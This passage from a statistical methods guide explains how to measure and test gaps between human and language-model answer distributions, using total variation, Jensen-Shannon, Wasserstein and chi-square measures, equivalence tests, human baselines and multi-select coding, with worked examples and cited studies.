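W(p, q) = Σₖ |Fₚ(k) − F_q(k)|

where F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. For people these running totals are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1, and for V they are 0.80, 0.90, 1 and 1. The differences are 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which makes 0.45 steps. In terms of moving answers, 20 per cent go one step from B to A, 5 per cent go two steps from C, and 5 per cent go three steps from D.

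This makes sense only if the answers have a meaningful order. If A to D are unrelated answers to a reasoning problem, a researcher could just as well list them as D, A, B, C, and the distance would drop to 0.35 even though nobody's answers had changed.

Longer scales allow larger distances, so researchers usually divide the distance by the length of the scale. Here the scale is three steps long, which gives 0.15. Santurkar and colleagues subtracted this result from 1 to get an alignment score, which would be 0.85 for V. Such scores look high even for poor matches. On this item, a model that spreads its answers evenly over the four options scores 0.75, and so does a model that always answers B.

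Small differences between alignment scores can also hide large relative differences in distance. When *Speak vs. Know* had Qwen2.5-72B answer for people in 66 countries and regions, its token probabilities scored 0.765 and its stated percentages 0.875. Subtracting these scores from 1 gives distances of 0.235 and 0.125, so the distance was almost twice as large with token probabilities.

### When two measures rank two models differently

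Model Y from the earlier example gives A and C as often as people do but swaps the shares of B and D, so its shares for A, B, C and D are 50, 5, 15 and 30 per cent. The table compares Y with V. In every row, a lower value means the model's answers are closer to people's.

| Measure | Model V | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Kullback-Leibler, people to model | infinite | 0.65 |
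| Kullback-Leibler, model to people | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.092 | 0.143 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Chi-square, human shares in the denominator | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| Wasserstein, in steps | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Y is closer by total variation, because fewer of its answers would have to change. V is closer by Jensen-Shannon and chi-square divergence, because Y chooses D six times as often as people do, and these measures weight large ratios more heavily. V is also closer by Wasserstein distance, because Y's misplaced answers have to move two steps. With Kullback-Leibler divergence, which model is closer depends on the direction in which the divergence is computed.

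Which model is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. Y predicts the exact share of people who get the item right, while V is far off. But V is the better match for a researcher studying mistakes. Among wrong answers only, people choose B, C and D 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50, 50 and 0 per cent for V and 10, 30 and 60 per cent for Y. The total variation distance on wrong answers is 0.20 for V and 0.50 for Y, so leaving out the correct option reverses the ranking even though the formula is the same.

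Measures don't always conflict in this way. Wang and colleagues compared people with three models on 100 puzzles using total variation, Jensen-Shannon distance and Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. By all three measures, every pair of models was on average closer together than any model was to people. Such agreement makes a finding more convincing, because the finding doesn't depend on how much weight a measure gives to rare answers. But none of the three measures accounts for the order of the options, so their agreement would not settle a dispute about an ordered scale.

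### Choosing a measure for the type of answer

For unordered options, such as the answers to most reasoning problems, total variation is the easiest to explain, and JSD is useful when rare answers matter. Hong and colleagues point out that many multiple-choice options have no meaningful distance between them, which rules out Wasserstein distance. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, used total variation for the unordered questions in the World Values Survey and Wasserstein distance for the ordered ones. They note that total variation is a special case of Wasserstein distance in which all different options are equally far apart.

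For answers on an ordered scale, the measure should account for how far apart the answers are. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects Kullback-Leibler divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for agreement scales because both treat a shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" the same as a shift from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". On one of its questions, about religion, 37 per cent of middle-aged American men chose 10, the top of the scale, and the rest were widely spread. The model put 90 per cent of its probability on 5. Wasserstein distance, unlike the other two measures, reflects how far 5 is from the answers people gave.

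Wasserstein distance can also fail to distinguish between models when the public is divided. Suppose half of the public chooses 1 on a ten-point scale and half chooses 10. A model that always answers 5 is 4.5 steps away, and so is a model that always answers 1. Total variation is 1.0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, because nobody chooses 5 and half the public chooses 1. Both measures are worth reporting for a polarised question.

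The formula also treats neighbouring options as equally far apart, though the step from "agree" to "disagree" may be larger than the step from "strongly agree" to "agree". Some options don't belong on the scale. One question that Hong and colleagues gave to a model offered four levels of safety from crime, followed by "Refused". The researcher has to compare refusals separately, because a refusal is not one step beyond "not at all safe". Whether a scale is ordered can also be a matter of judgement. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance for age and income but treats education as unordered, although one could rank levels of schooling.

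Researchers who are unsure which measure to use can report two, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) does with total variation and Wasserstein distance. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead combines Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance into a single score with equal weights. The combined score is harder to interpret, because a reader can't tell from it whether a model's answers are merely wrong or far off.

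Wasserstein distance is best suited to continuous ratings, such as the likelihoods from 0 to 100 that Kamath and colleagues collected. With equal numbers of human and model ratings, the researcher sorts both lists from lowest to highest, pairs them in order, and averages the absolute differences. If three people answer 20, 50 and 90 and a model answers 50, 55 and 60, the differences are 30, 5 and 30, an average of about 22 points. The two means differ by less than 2 points, so comparing means alone would suggest a near-perfect match.

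Total variation works badly on such data. If everyone answers 70 and the model always answers 72, the distance is 1, the maximum, because the two sets of answers have no rating in common. This is a practical problem because people often give round numbers. Grouping the ratings into bins helps, but the result then depends on where the bins begin and end. The ratings 70 and 72 fall in the same bin if it runs from 70 to 79, but in different bins if one ends at 71. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* gives a mathematical example of the same effect, using a distribution that ripples around the uniform distribution. As the ripples become finer, the Wasserstein distance between the two shrinks to zero, while total variation stays at about 0.32.

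### Correlation across items

Instead of measuring a distance on each item, researchers often correlate shares across items. They take one share per item, such as the share of correct answers, from people (pᵢ) and from the model (qᵢ), where i now stands for an item:

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)²]

p̄ and q̄ are the averages over all items. The correlation is 1 if the model's shares rise in exact proportion as people's rise, and 0 if there is no linear relation. It is a good test of whether items that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Wu and colleagues used its square to measure fit in *CogGym*.

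A model's answers can correlate highly with people's and still have the wrong spread. Suppose that on five yes-or-no items the share of people who say yes is 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent, and the model's shares are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The correlation is 1, yet the model is unanimous on two items where people are divided, and the total variation distance averages 0.18. The correlation formula subtracts each side's average and rescales its spread, so a model can be too extreme, or say yes too often on every item, without lowering the correlation.

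Correlation can also be high within a single item when the two distributions differ. Across the four options of the first example, the shares of people and V have a correlation of 0.90, although 30 per cent of V's answers would have to change to match people's. Wang and colleagues show that the correlation between the logarithms of the shares is always 1 if the model's shares are proportional to the human shares raised to some positive power. Changing a model's temperature raises its probabilities to such a power and rescales them to sum to 1. If a model matched people perfectly on the first example, lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.5 would leave the log correlation at 1 but raise the total variation distance from 0 to 0.18.

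Mixing different kinds of items can change a correlation's sign. Wang and colleagues estimated how hard each puzzle was for people from their response times, and for models from the length of their reasoning. Within the five types of puzzle, the correlation between people and each model averaged 0.59 to 0.72, but across all 100 puzzles it was between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, and such differences between types outweighed the agreement within them. A correlation of answer shares over a mixed test can be misleading in the same way.

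### Averaging over items

The usual method is to compute a distance for each item and average the results. Pooling the answers across items first can hide real gaps. If people choose A 70 per cent of the time on one item and 30 per cent on another, and a model does the reverse, the average total variation distance is 0.40. When the two items are pooled, people and the model each choose A half the time, so the distance is zero.

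An average can also hide differences between groups of items. Wang and colleagues gave each type of puzzle equal weight and found that, on average, the models were closer to one another than to people. For arithmetic puzzles, however, the Jensen-Shannon distance between people and Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.41, smaller than the distance between any two of the models.

Distances on items with different numbers of options are not directly comparable, because merging options can reduce total variation distance but never increase it. The same model can therefore seem closer to people on a test with coarser options. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that people and models gave to material from the debates. GPT-5's total variation distance from people was 0.57 with detailed labels and 0.33 with broad ones.

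Averaging over different measures causes a similar problem. Williams and colleagues combined total variation on unordered questions with scaled Wasserstein distance on ordered ones. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but the scaled Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never larger than their total variation, and is often much smaller (0.15 against 0.30 for model V). Ordered questions therefore tend to look better matched. This matters little when two models answer the same questions, but it can distort a comparison between topics if one has more ordered questions than the other.

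Averaging distances item by item also leaves out how answers to different questions are related. Williams and colleagues measured this separately. For each pair of questions with ordered answers, they correlated the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and then compared these correlations between people and models. They tested a small model, Phi-3, either with persona prompts or with extra training on posts from Reddit forums for each group. The extra training brought the answers to individual questions closer to people's for all ten groups, and it helped more than persona prompts for eight of them.

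Which method better reproduced the links between questions depended on the measure. Persona prompts matched the human pattern of links slightly better (a correlation of 0.16, against 0.09 for extra training), but extra training gave a smaller typical error in the strength of each link (0.64, against 0.68). Neither method came close to the human pattern, which had a correlation of 0.999 between two random halves of the survey respondents.

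## How can one tell whether a gap is real, and whether it is large?

Model V, the invented model from the last section, would have to change 30 per cent of its answers to match people's. But two groups of people from the same population rarely give exactly the same answers, so some gap would appear even if a model matched the population perfectly. A researcher needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. Even a gap larger than that may not matter in practice, and judging whether it does takes a different kind of comparison.

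### The chi-square test of homogeneity

The chi-square test of homogeneity checks whether two sets of counts could come from the same distribution. Suppose 100 people each answer the four-option item once, and V answers it in 100 separate sessions.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Model V | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Both together | 130 | 40 | 25 | 5 | 200 |
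| Expected in each group | 65 | 20 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

If people and V shared one distribution, the best estimate of it would come from all 200 answers together. Of these, 65 per cent are A, so each group of 100 should contain about 65 As. The test takes the difference between each observed count O and its expected count E, squares it, divides by E, and adds up the results for all eight counts:

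χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Option A contributes 15²/65 for people and the same for V, a total of 6.9. Option B contributes 10.0, C contributes 1.0 and D contributes 5.0, so χ² is 22.9.

How unusual a χ² value is depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. Two groups and k options give k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 3 here. Chance alone would then give a χ² above 7.8 only 5 per cent of the time, and researchers usually call values above that threshold statistically significant. The p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a χ² at least as large as the observed one, is about 4 in 100,000 for 22.9.

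With 20 answers on each side and the same proportions, every term in χ² shrinks to a fifth of its previous value. χ² falls to 4.6 and the p-value rises to 0.20, which is not significant. V is just as far from people as before, but 20 answers a side are too few to rule out chance. With these proportions, the result would become significant at about 35 answers a side.

A related test, the goodness-of-fit test, treats the human proportions as exact. The expected counts for V are then 50, 30, 15 and 5, and χ² is 38.0, or 100 times the chi-square divergence in the last section. Treating the human proportions as exact is reasonable when many thousands of people answered, but not when only 100 did, because their proportions contain sampling error too. If 100 people and 100 model answers came from the same four-option distribution, the goodness-of-fit test would give a significant result about 27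 per cent of the time instead of 5.

### Small counts and permutation tests

The threshold of 7.8 is approximate and becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. A common rule is that every cell of the table should have an expected count of at least 5. Option D's expected count is 2.5 with 100 answers a side and 0.5 with 20. Merging D with C would raise the count but hide the fact that V never chooses D.

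Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It adds up the probabilities of all tables that have the same row and column totals as the observed table and are no more likely than it.

A permutation test reaches a similar result by shuffling. In the smaller example, the researcher pools all 40 answers (26 As, 8 Bs, 5 Cs and 1 D), deals 20 at random to "people" and 20 to "model", and computes χ². After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a χ² of at least 4.6. Counting every possible shuffle gives 0.19, which is close to the approximate value of 0.20. The permutation test also works with any other measure of the gap, such as total variation or Wasserstein distance.

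### How much Jensen-Shannon divergence does chance produce?

A close relative of χ² is the likelihood-ratio statistic, G:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

When both sides have n answers, each expected count is n times the average of the two distributions, which is also the average that Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses. The sum then simplifies to

G = 2n [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] = 4n × JSD

with JSD in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. For V, with 100 answers a side, G is 4 × 100 × 0.0635, or 25.4, close to the χ² of 22.9.

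If both samples come from the same distribution, G averages roughly k − 1, so their JSD averages about (k − 1)/(4n) nats by chance alone. The table gives this average in bits for an item with four options.

| Answers on each side | Average JSD from chance | JSD that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.054 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

V's divergence of 0.092 bits is far beyond chance with 100 answers a side, but not with 20.

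Averaging over many items doesn't remove this noise, because JSD is never negative and the errors can't cancel. A perfect model tested on 200 four-option items, with 20 people and 20 runs on each, would still average about 0.054 bits. Extra model runs can at most halve this average, to (k − 1)/(8n) nats for n people and k options, because the noise from the human sample remains.

### Two studies that used these tests

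Hong and colleagues used significance tests because they considered any cut-off for a "large" distance subjective. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer 498 contentious survey questions as a member of various groups, defined by traits such as race, age and income. They then ran a permutation test with a chi-square statistic for each question and group. In every group, the model's answers differed significantly from people's on at least 75 per cent of the questions, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

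The model did worse on questions that divided people. Its answers differed significantly from people's in about 35 per cent of the groups on the questions with the lowest entropy, and in nearly all of the groups on those with the highest. A model that gives almost the same answer every time would produce this pattern, since it can match people only where they agree.

As a check, Hong and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which takes the largest difference between the two sets of running totals. For V this is 0.30, at option A. The 5 per cent threshold for samples of n₁ and n₂ answers is approximately

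1.36 × √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂))

The threshold is 0.19 for 100 answers a side and 0.43 for 20, so V again differs significantly only in the larger sample. Like Wasserstein distance, the test needs ordered answers. The threshold also assumes a continuous scale, so the test misses some real differences when there are only a few options. Even so, the results were similar to those of the permutation test.

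GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, although the method works on any model. But it doesn't really solve the problem of the subjective cut-off, because a p-value shows whether chance could explain a gap, not whether the gap is large.

Models that always give the same answer cause another difficulty because they leave empty cells in the tables that compare them with people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) examines the hypocrisy of using statistics about men's and women's jobs in one's own estimates while condemning someone else who does so. Psychologists had found it in people in 2019, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed it more strongly. In one experiment, participants read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and said who was more likely to be a doctor. Of 199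 people, 93 per cent said that the two were equally likely, and each model said so in all 210 runs. Despite the empty cell in each table, the chi-square test gave a significant result (χ² = 13.2 with 1 degree of freedom), as did Fisher's exact test.

In a follow-up about other jobs, Vitali and Banaji instead marked tables with an empty cell as "not testable". For example, 36 per cent of people thought that a man who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had, while Claude never gave this answer. But a chi-square test needs only expected counts above zero, so a table is untestable only if people and the model all give the same answer. The calculation that gave 13.2 for the surgeons gives about 90 here. The odds ratio, which measures the size of the difference, can't be calculated because it involves dividing by zero. Leaving out every table with an empty cell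 removes some of the largest gaps in the data.

### Why more answers can mislead

If the proportions stay the same, χ² doubles when the number of answers doubles. Suppose a model matches people except that it chooses A 52 per cent of the time instead of 50, and B 28 per cent instead of 30. With 100 answers each from the model and from people, χ² is about 0.1, which is not significant. With around 7,200 each, the same difference becomes significant, though few researchers would consider it important.

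Researchers can easily collect thousands of model answers and compare them with a small human sample. In a test of homogeneity, the extra answers can raise χ² only so far, because the test allows for the uncertainty about people. A goodness-of-fit test treats the human sample's proportions as exact, so if the model's proportions differ from them at all, χ² grows without limit as answers are added. Suppose that a population is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, but 46 of the 100 people in the sample say yes. A model that says yes in exactly half of 10,000 runs matches the population. Yet the goodness-of-fit test gives a χ² of 64 with 1 degree of freedom, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference, while the test of homogeneity gives 0.6.

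The same problem affects confidence intervals, the ranges of values that are compatible with the data. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which 40 per cent of people would say yes and a model says yes 60 per cent of the time. If a researcher uses the model's answers to estimate the human figure, the interval excludes the true 40 per cent from about 18 runs onwards, and further runs only narrow it around the wrong value.

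The tests also assume that answers are independent. In the experiment behind *Beyond Averages*, 52 Koreans answered questions about buying instant noodles under 12 different promotions. That makes 624 answers to each question, but someone who likes one brand will tend to choose it each time. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 624 would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones (624 divided by 1 + 11 × 0.3). To allow for this, a researcher can resample whole people instead of single answers. *Beyond Averages* resampled the 12 promotions, so its confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty from having only 52 people.

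Answers from separate sessions with a model are independent draws, but they all come from one model with one prompt. Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 tasks to 100 Americans and to six models, with 100 runs per model. When they changed the order of the options in some of the tasks, all six models made substantially different choices, although none of the orders brought their choices close to people's. A hundred runs measure a model's response to one version of a question quite precisely, but they don't show how it would respond to other versions. For that, the number of versions tested matters more than the number of runs.

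### Testing many items

At the 5 per cent level, 30 independent tests of a model that matches people perfectly would produce at least one significant result 79 per cent of the time. The Holm method is a common correction. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less. For 498 questions the strictest threshold is 0.0001, and a permutation test needs about 10,000 shuffles to give a p-value that small.

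For each task, Arunasalam and colleagues first ran one test across all seven groups (people and the six models), then compared the groups in pairs if that test was significant. They used the Holm method at both steps. Because many of their counts were small, they used Fisher's exact test for the 22 tasks with categorical answers. All six models differed significantly from people on 21 of the 30 tasks. Some gaps were very large. When offered a fruit basket from a farmers' market for $50 or from a chain store for $45, 76 per cent of people chose the market. Claude always chose it, and the other five models chose it at most 5 per cent of the time.

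Across all tasks and models, 14 of the 180 comparisons with people showed no significant difference. A smaller study would have found more such results, so they don't show that the models matched people.

### Showing that two distributions are close

A result that isn't significant is weak evidence that people and a model answer alike, because a test can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small. A researcher could therefore make a model look more human by asking fewer people. With 20 answers from people and 20 from the model, the chi-square test would miss a difference as large as V's more than half the time.

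Some tests also miss certain kinds of difference between distributions. Vitali and Banaji compared people's and GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of a person who said that the male surgeon was more likely to be a doctor. A rank test, which mainly detects whether one side tends to give higher ratings, found no significant difference (p = 0.49). But people's ratings were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.41 compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o.

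To show that a gap is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin ε, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to reject two claims: that the model's share is at least ε higher than people's, and that it is at least ε lower. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends this procedure, known as two one-sided tests, for checking whether an experiment has the same effect on a model as on people. If both claims are rejected at the 5 per cent level, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −ε and +ε. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) applied this confidence-interval rule when comparing exam questions written by models with real ones.

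In one comparison from the follow-up on other jobs, GPT-4o answered in 43.8 per cent of 210 runs that a man who had poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who had done so. Among 205 people, 41.5 per cent gave that answer. The difference is not significant (chi-square test, p = 0.63), but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5.6 to +10.3 percentage points, so an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points narrowly fails. The data are compatible with no gap and also with a gap of 10 points.

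Showing equivalence within a narrow margin requires a very large sample. Suppose the true share is 50 per cent for both the model and people, and the researcher wants an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence. A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 430 answers from each, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,700. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* gives one point as a typical margin for responses between 0 and 1, which would require about 43,000. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* chose a margin of 0.2 standard deviations partly because 0.1 would have required impractically large samples.

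The choice of margin can decide the result, so researchers should set it before they see the data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support. For the construction workers, this would be 10.3 points, which is more informative than "no significant difference".

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how often models solved puzzles in English and in Korean, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, although four of them also showed a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points.

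Equivalence tests also treat a model that is better than people as a mismatch. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which is about whether a model can replace human annotators, originally required only that the model be no worse than they are. When it switched to an equivalence rule in a simulation, the pass rate for better-than-human models fell from 98 to 3 per cent. An equivalence rule is therefore suitable for testing whether a model resembles people, but not for someone who just wants good labels.

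To compare whole distributions, the researcher can instead set a margin on the distance between them and check whether the upper end of the distance's confidence interval falls below that margin. The margin still has to be justified, most naturally by how much people differ among themselves.

### Comparing the gap with the gap between people

Cramér's V (unrelated to model V) is a common measure of size for chi-square tests. For two groups it is √(χ²/N), where N is the total number of answers, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the four-option example, it is 0.34 with either 100 or 20 answers per group, because the sample size cancels out. But with 20 per group, chance alone would give about 0.25 on average. The 0.34 also doesn't show whether a second group of people would have come any closer to the first.

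One can judge a gap by comparing it with the human-human baseline, which is the gap between two separate samples of people on the same items. On the four-option item, the total variation distance between two groups of 100 people from the same population would average about 0.09. Model V's distance of 0.30 is more than three times as large.

If there is only one human sample, the researcher can split it in half at random, as Wu and colleagues did in *CogGym*. But smaller groups are noisier, which can make the model look better than it is. Splitting 100 people into two groups of 50 gives an average JSD of about 0.022 bits on a four-option item, while a perfect model with unlimited runs, compared with all 100 people, would average about 0.005. A moderately inaccurate model could therefore seem closer to people than people are to one another. To make the noise equal in both comparisons, the researcher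 can compare one half of the people with 50 model answers, and then compare the same half with the other 50 people.

The baseline also depends on who is in the sample. *AltRA-Test* uses agreement among human annotators as its standard, and found that its test favours a model that labels like the larger group. A model could pass the test against a mixed sample and still match a minority within it poorly.

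### Uniform, pooled and mean-only baselines

Researchers can also compare a model with simple rules that use no model. *Beyond Averages* used three such baselines. The uniform baseline gives every possible answer an equal share. The pooled baseline combines people's answers to all 12 promotions and predicts that same distribution for each one. The mean-only baseline puts all its weight on the average human answer for each promotion, or on the most popular brand where answers can't be averaged.

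The human data came from an unpublished 2010 survey, so the results are unlikely to be in the ten models' training data. Participants said whether they would buy noodles, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs they would buy. The table gives the average distance from people's answers, measured by JSD for the first two questions and by Wasserstein distance, in packs, for the third.

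| | Buy or not | Brand | Number of packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.641 |
| Mean-only | 0.000 | 0.216 | 2.665 |
| Uniform | 0.209 | 0.109 | 4.623 |
| Best model | 0.003 | 0.014 | 1.467 |

The question of whether to buy shows why a small distance means little without a baseline. Four of the models said that they would buy under every promotion and still had a JSD of only 0.025. They scored so well because about 95 per cent of the human answers were also yes. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 0.003, but the pooled baseline was closer still. (The mean-only baseline is perfect here because the average of yes-or-no answers determines the whole distribution.)

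For brands, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, easily beat all three baselines, so it had evidently captured something about how promotions change people's choices. For the number of packs, no model came near the pooled baseline. Eight of the ten models fell between the pooled and mean-only baselines, and the other two did worse than both. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the average number of packs but ranked only fourth by Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions.

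However, the pooled baseline is harder to beat than it looks. It uses human answers from the same experiment, which the models didn't have. *Beyond Averages* also notes that the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, which helps a baseline that ignores promotions. The same 52 people answered under every promotion, so the pooled distribution reflects their particular habits, and even a new group of 52 people might not have beaten it.

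### Scores scaled against a uniform guess

Distances are easier to compare across items when a baseline is built into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a collection of 20 datasets of human answers, divide a model's total variation distance by that of a uniform guess u:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(p, q) / TV(p, u))

A score of 100 means the model matches people perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a uniform guess, which gives every option an equal share. A model that scores 40 is 60 per cent as far from people as the uniform guess is, and a model with a negative score is farther from people than the uniform guess. On the four-option item, the uniform guess and model V both have a distance of 0.30, so V scores 0. Model Y, with a distance of 0.25, scores 17. A model that always answers A has a distance of 0.50 and scores −67.

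The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the uniform guess then matches them exactly and the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance across the dataset. This makes the score on a single item depend on the other items. If the average is 0.40, V scores 25 instead of 0, and if it is 0.20, V scores −50. A score of zero still means "as close to people's answers as the uniform guess" only when it is the average over the whole dataset.

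A uniform guess is easy to beat when people largely agree. If 95 per cent of people say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always says yes scores 89 by the original formula. Sampling noise may also make a score of 100 unattainable. A second group of 100 people answering the four-option item would score only about 71 against the first group. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing datasets with many participants, but scores on smaller samples need a human-human baseline for comparison.

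### How many people is a model worth?

Huang and colleagues express the size of the gap as a number of people. They compare a model to a call centre where a fixed number of real people work, and a randomly chosen one answers each call. Someone who calls often enough learns exactly what these people think, but nothing more. The fewer people the call centre has, the worse they represent the public.

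To estimate the number, the researcher needs a set of questions with known human answers. For each question, the researcher uses the first k model answers to compute a confidence interval for the human result, then widens it by a factor of √C. The intervals shrink as k grows, and eventually too many of them miss the human results. The estimated number of people is the largest k before this happens, divided by C.

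For yes-or-no questions, this number is tied to the chi-square divergence with the model's shares in the denominator. If the human share is μ and the model's is ν, the divergence is

Δ = (μ − ν)² / (ν(1 − ν))

and at the 95 per cent level the model is worth roughly 3.84/Δ people, where Δ is a value that the model stays below on about 95 per cent of questions. With shares of 40 and 60 per cent, Δ is 0.167 and the result is 23 people. This agrees with ordinary polling, since a survey of 23 people has a margin of error of about 20 points. The number is small for a model that is nearly unanimous where people aren't, because ν(1 − ν) is then close to zero.

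Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from the Pew surveys and 412 school mathematics questions. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o did best, and its answers were about as informative as a survey of 58 people. On the mathematics questions, the models had to estimate the share of students who would answer correctly, and none was as informative as a survey of more than around 20 people. For a yes-or-no share near one half, a survey of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, and a survey of 20 people about 22. Several of these models are now old, and each result applies only to the model and prompt tested.

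The figure is easier to grasp than a distance, but it can be misread. A model's error on a question is the same every time, so pooling GPT-4o's answers with those of 58 people doesn't amount to doubling the sample. The figure also depends heavily on the questions where the model does worst, because the intervals have to cover the human result on nearly all questions. The opinion task measured only the average answer on a scale from −1 to 1, which leaves out how divided people were.

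## What changes when respondents may select several answers?

The measures and tests so far assume that each respondent gives exactly one answer. On a multi-select item, such as a "choose all that apply" survey question, a respondent may select several options. The options' shares can then add up to more than 100 per cent, so they no longer form a single distribution. The researcher must decide how to code the answers before comparing people with a model, because the wrong coding can make completely different answers look identical.

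### Three ways to code the answers

The most detailed coding records each respondent's response pattern, which is the whole set of options they selected. An item with k options has up to 2ᵏ patterns, including the empty one, so four options give 16. Instructions can reduce this number, for example to six if respondents must select exactly two of the four options. Each respondent has one pattern, so the patterns' shares add up to 100 per cent, and the measures for unordered options apply as usual.

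A simpler coding records each option's selection rate, the share of respondents who select it. This takes only k numbers for k options, but it loses information about which options people select together. If 50 per cent of people select A and 50 per cent select B, the rates don't show whether they are the same people.

The researcher can also count how many options each respondent selected. This shows whether a model selects more options than people do, but not which ones. The average number selected equals the sum of the options' selection rates, so the counts add only information about how much respondents vary around that average.

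Suppose half the people select A and B and the other half select C and D, while the model selects A and C in half of its answers and B and D in the other half.

| Coding | People | Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates of A, B, C, D | 50% each | 50% each | 0 |
| Number of options selected | always 2 | always 2 | 0 |
| Response patterns | half AB, half CD | half AC, half BD | 1 bit |

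A chi-square test on the pooled selections, which counts how often each option appears across all answers, also gives zero. But people and the model never select the same combination of options, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) over patterns is 1 bit, its maximum. If A and B both follow from one misconception and C and D from another, each person holds one of the two, while every answer from the model mixes them. Recording how often respondents select each pair of options together, which takes six more numbers for four options, would also reveal the difference.

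JSD and total variation distance treat any two different patterns as equally far apart, so AB is as far from ABC as it is from CD. To treat similar patterns as closer, a researcher can use Wasserstein distance, with the distance between two patterns defined as the number of options on which they differ. In the example, every answer would have to change on two of the four options, so the distance is 2.

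### How a survey of security staff coded its answers

Giarimpampa and colleagues used whole option sets to compare models with individual experts. Six security professionals answered a questionnaire about AI in their work, and six models answered it ten times in the role of each professional. For each multi-select question, the researchers compared the model's most frequent option set with the professional's own.

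The study used two measures of similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of options that both respondents selected divided by the number that at least one of them selected. Hamming similarity is the share of all options on which they agree, including options that neither selected. Suppose a question has ten options, and an expert selects only A while a model selects only B. Jaccard similarity is 0, but Hamming similarity is 0.8 because neither selected the other eight. Hamming similarity can therefore make a poor match look good when the list is long and respondents select few options.

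Keeping only the most frequent set preserves information about which options the model selected together but discards the variation between runs. As a check, the researchers also built a set from every option that appeared in at least half the runs. This rule can produce an answer the model never gave. If a model selects AB, AC and BC equally often, each option appears in two-thirds of its answers, and the rule returns ABC.

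A further, Bayesian check included an option if its estimated probability was above one half. The estimate for an option that the model selected in x of ten runs is (x + 1)/12, so the model had to select an option in at least six runs for it to be included. The two checks can therefore differ only on options that the model selected in exactly five runs.

Overall, the models' answers had little in common with the experts'. But the six experts disagreed considerably with one another, and comparing one set of answers with another can't show whether a model reproduces the range of expert answers.

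Giarimpampa and colleagues also applied JSD and chi-square divergence to multi-select questions when they compared models with the 20 practitioners mentioned earlier, but they give no rule for converting selection rates into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates would hide differences in how many options were selected. If people select three options at rates of 80, 80 and 40 per cent and a model selects them at 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent for both, and the divergence is zero. Treating each option as a separate yes-or-no item preserves the difference, giving an average JSD of about 0.09 bits across the three options.

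### Why an ordinary chi-square test fails on pooled selections

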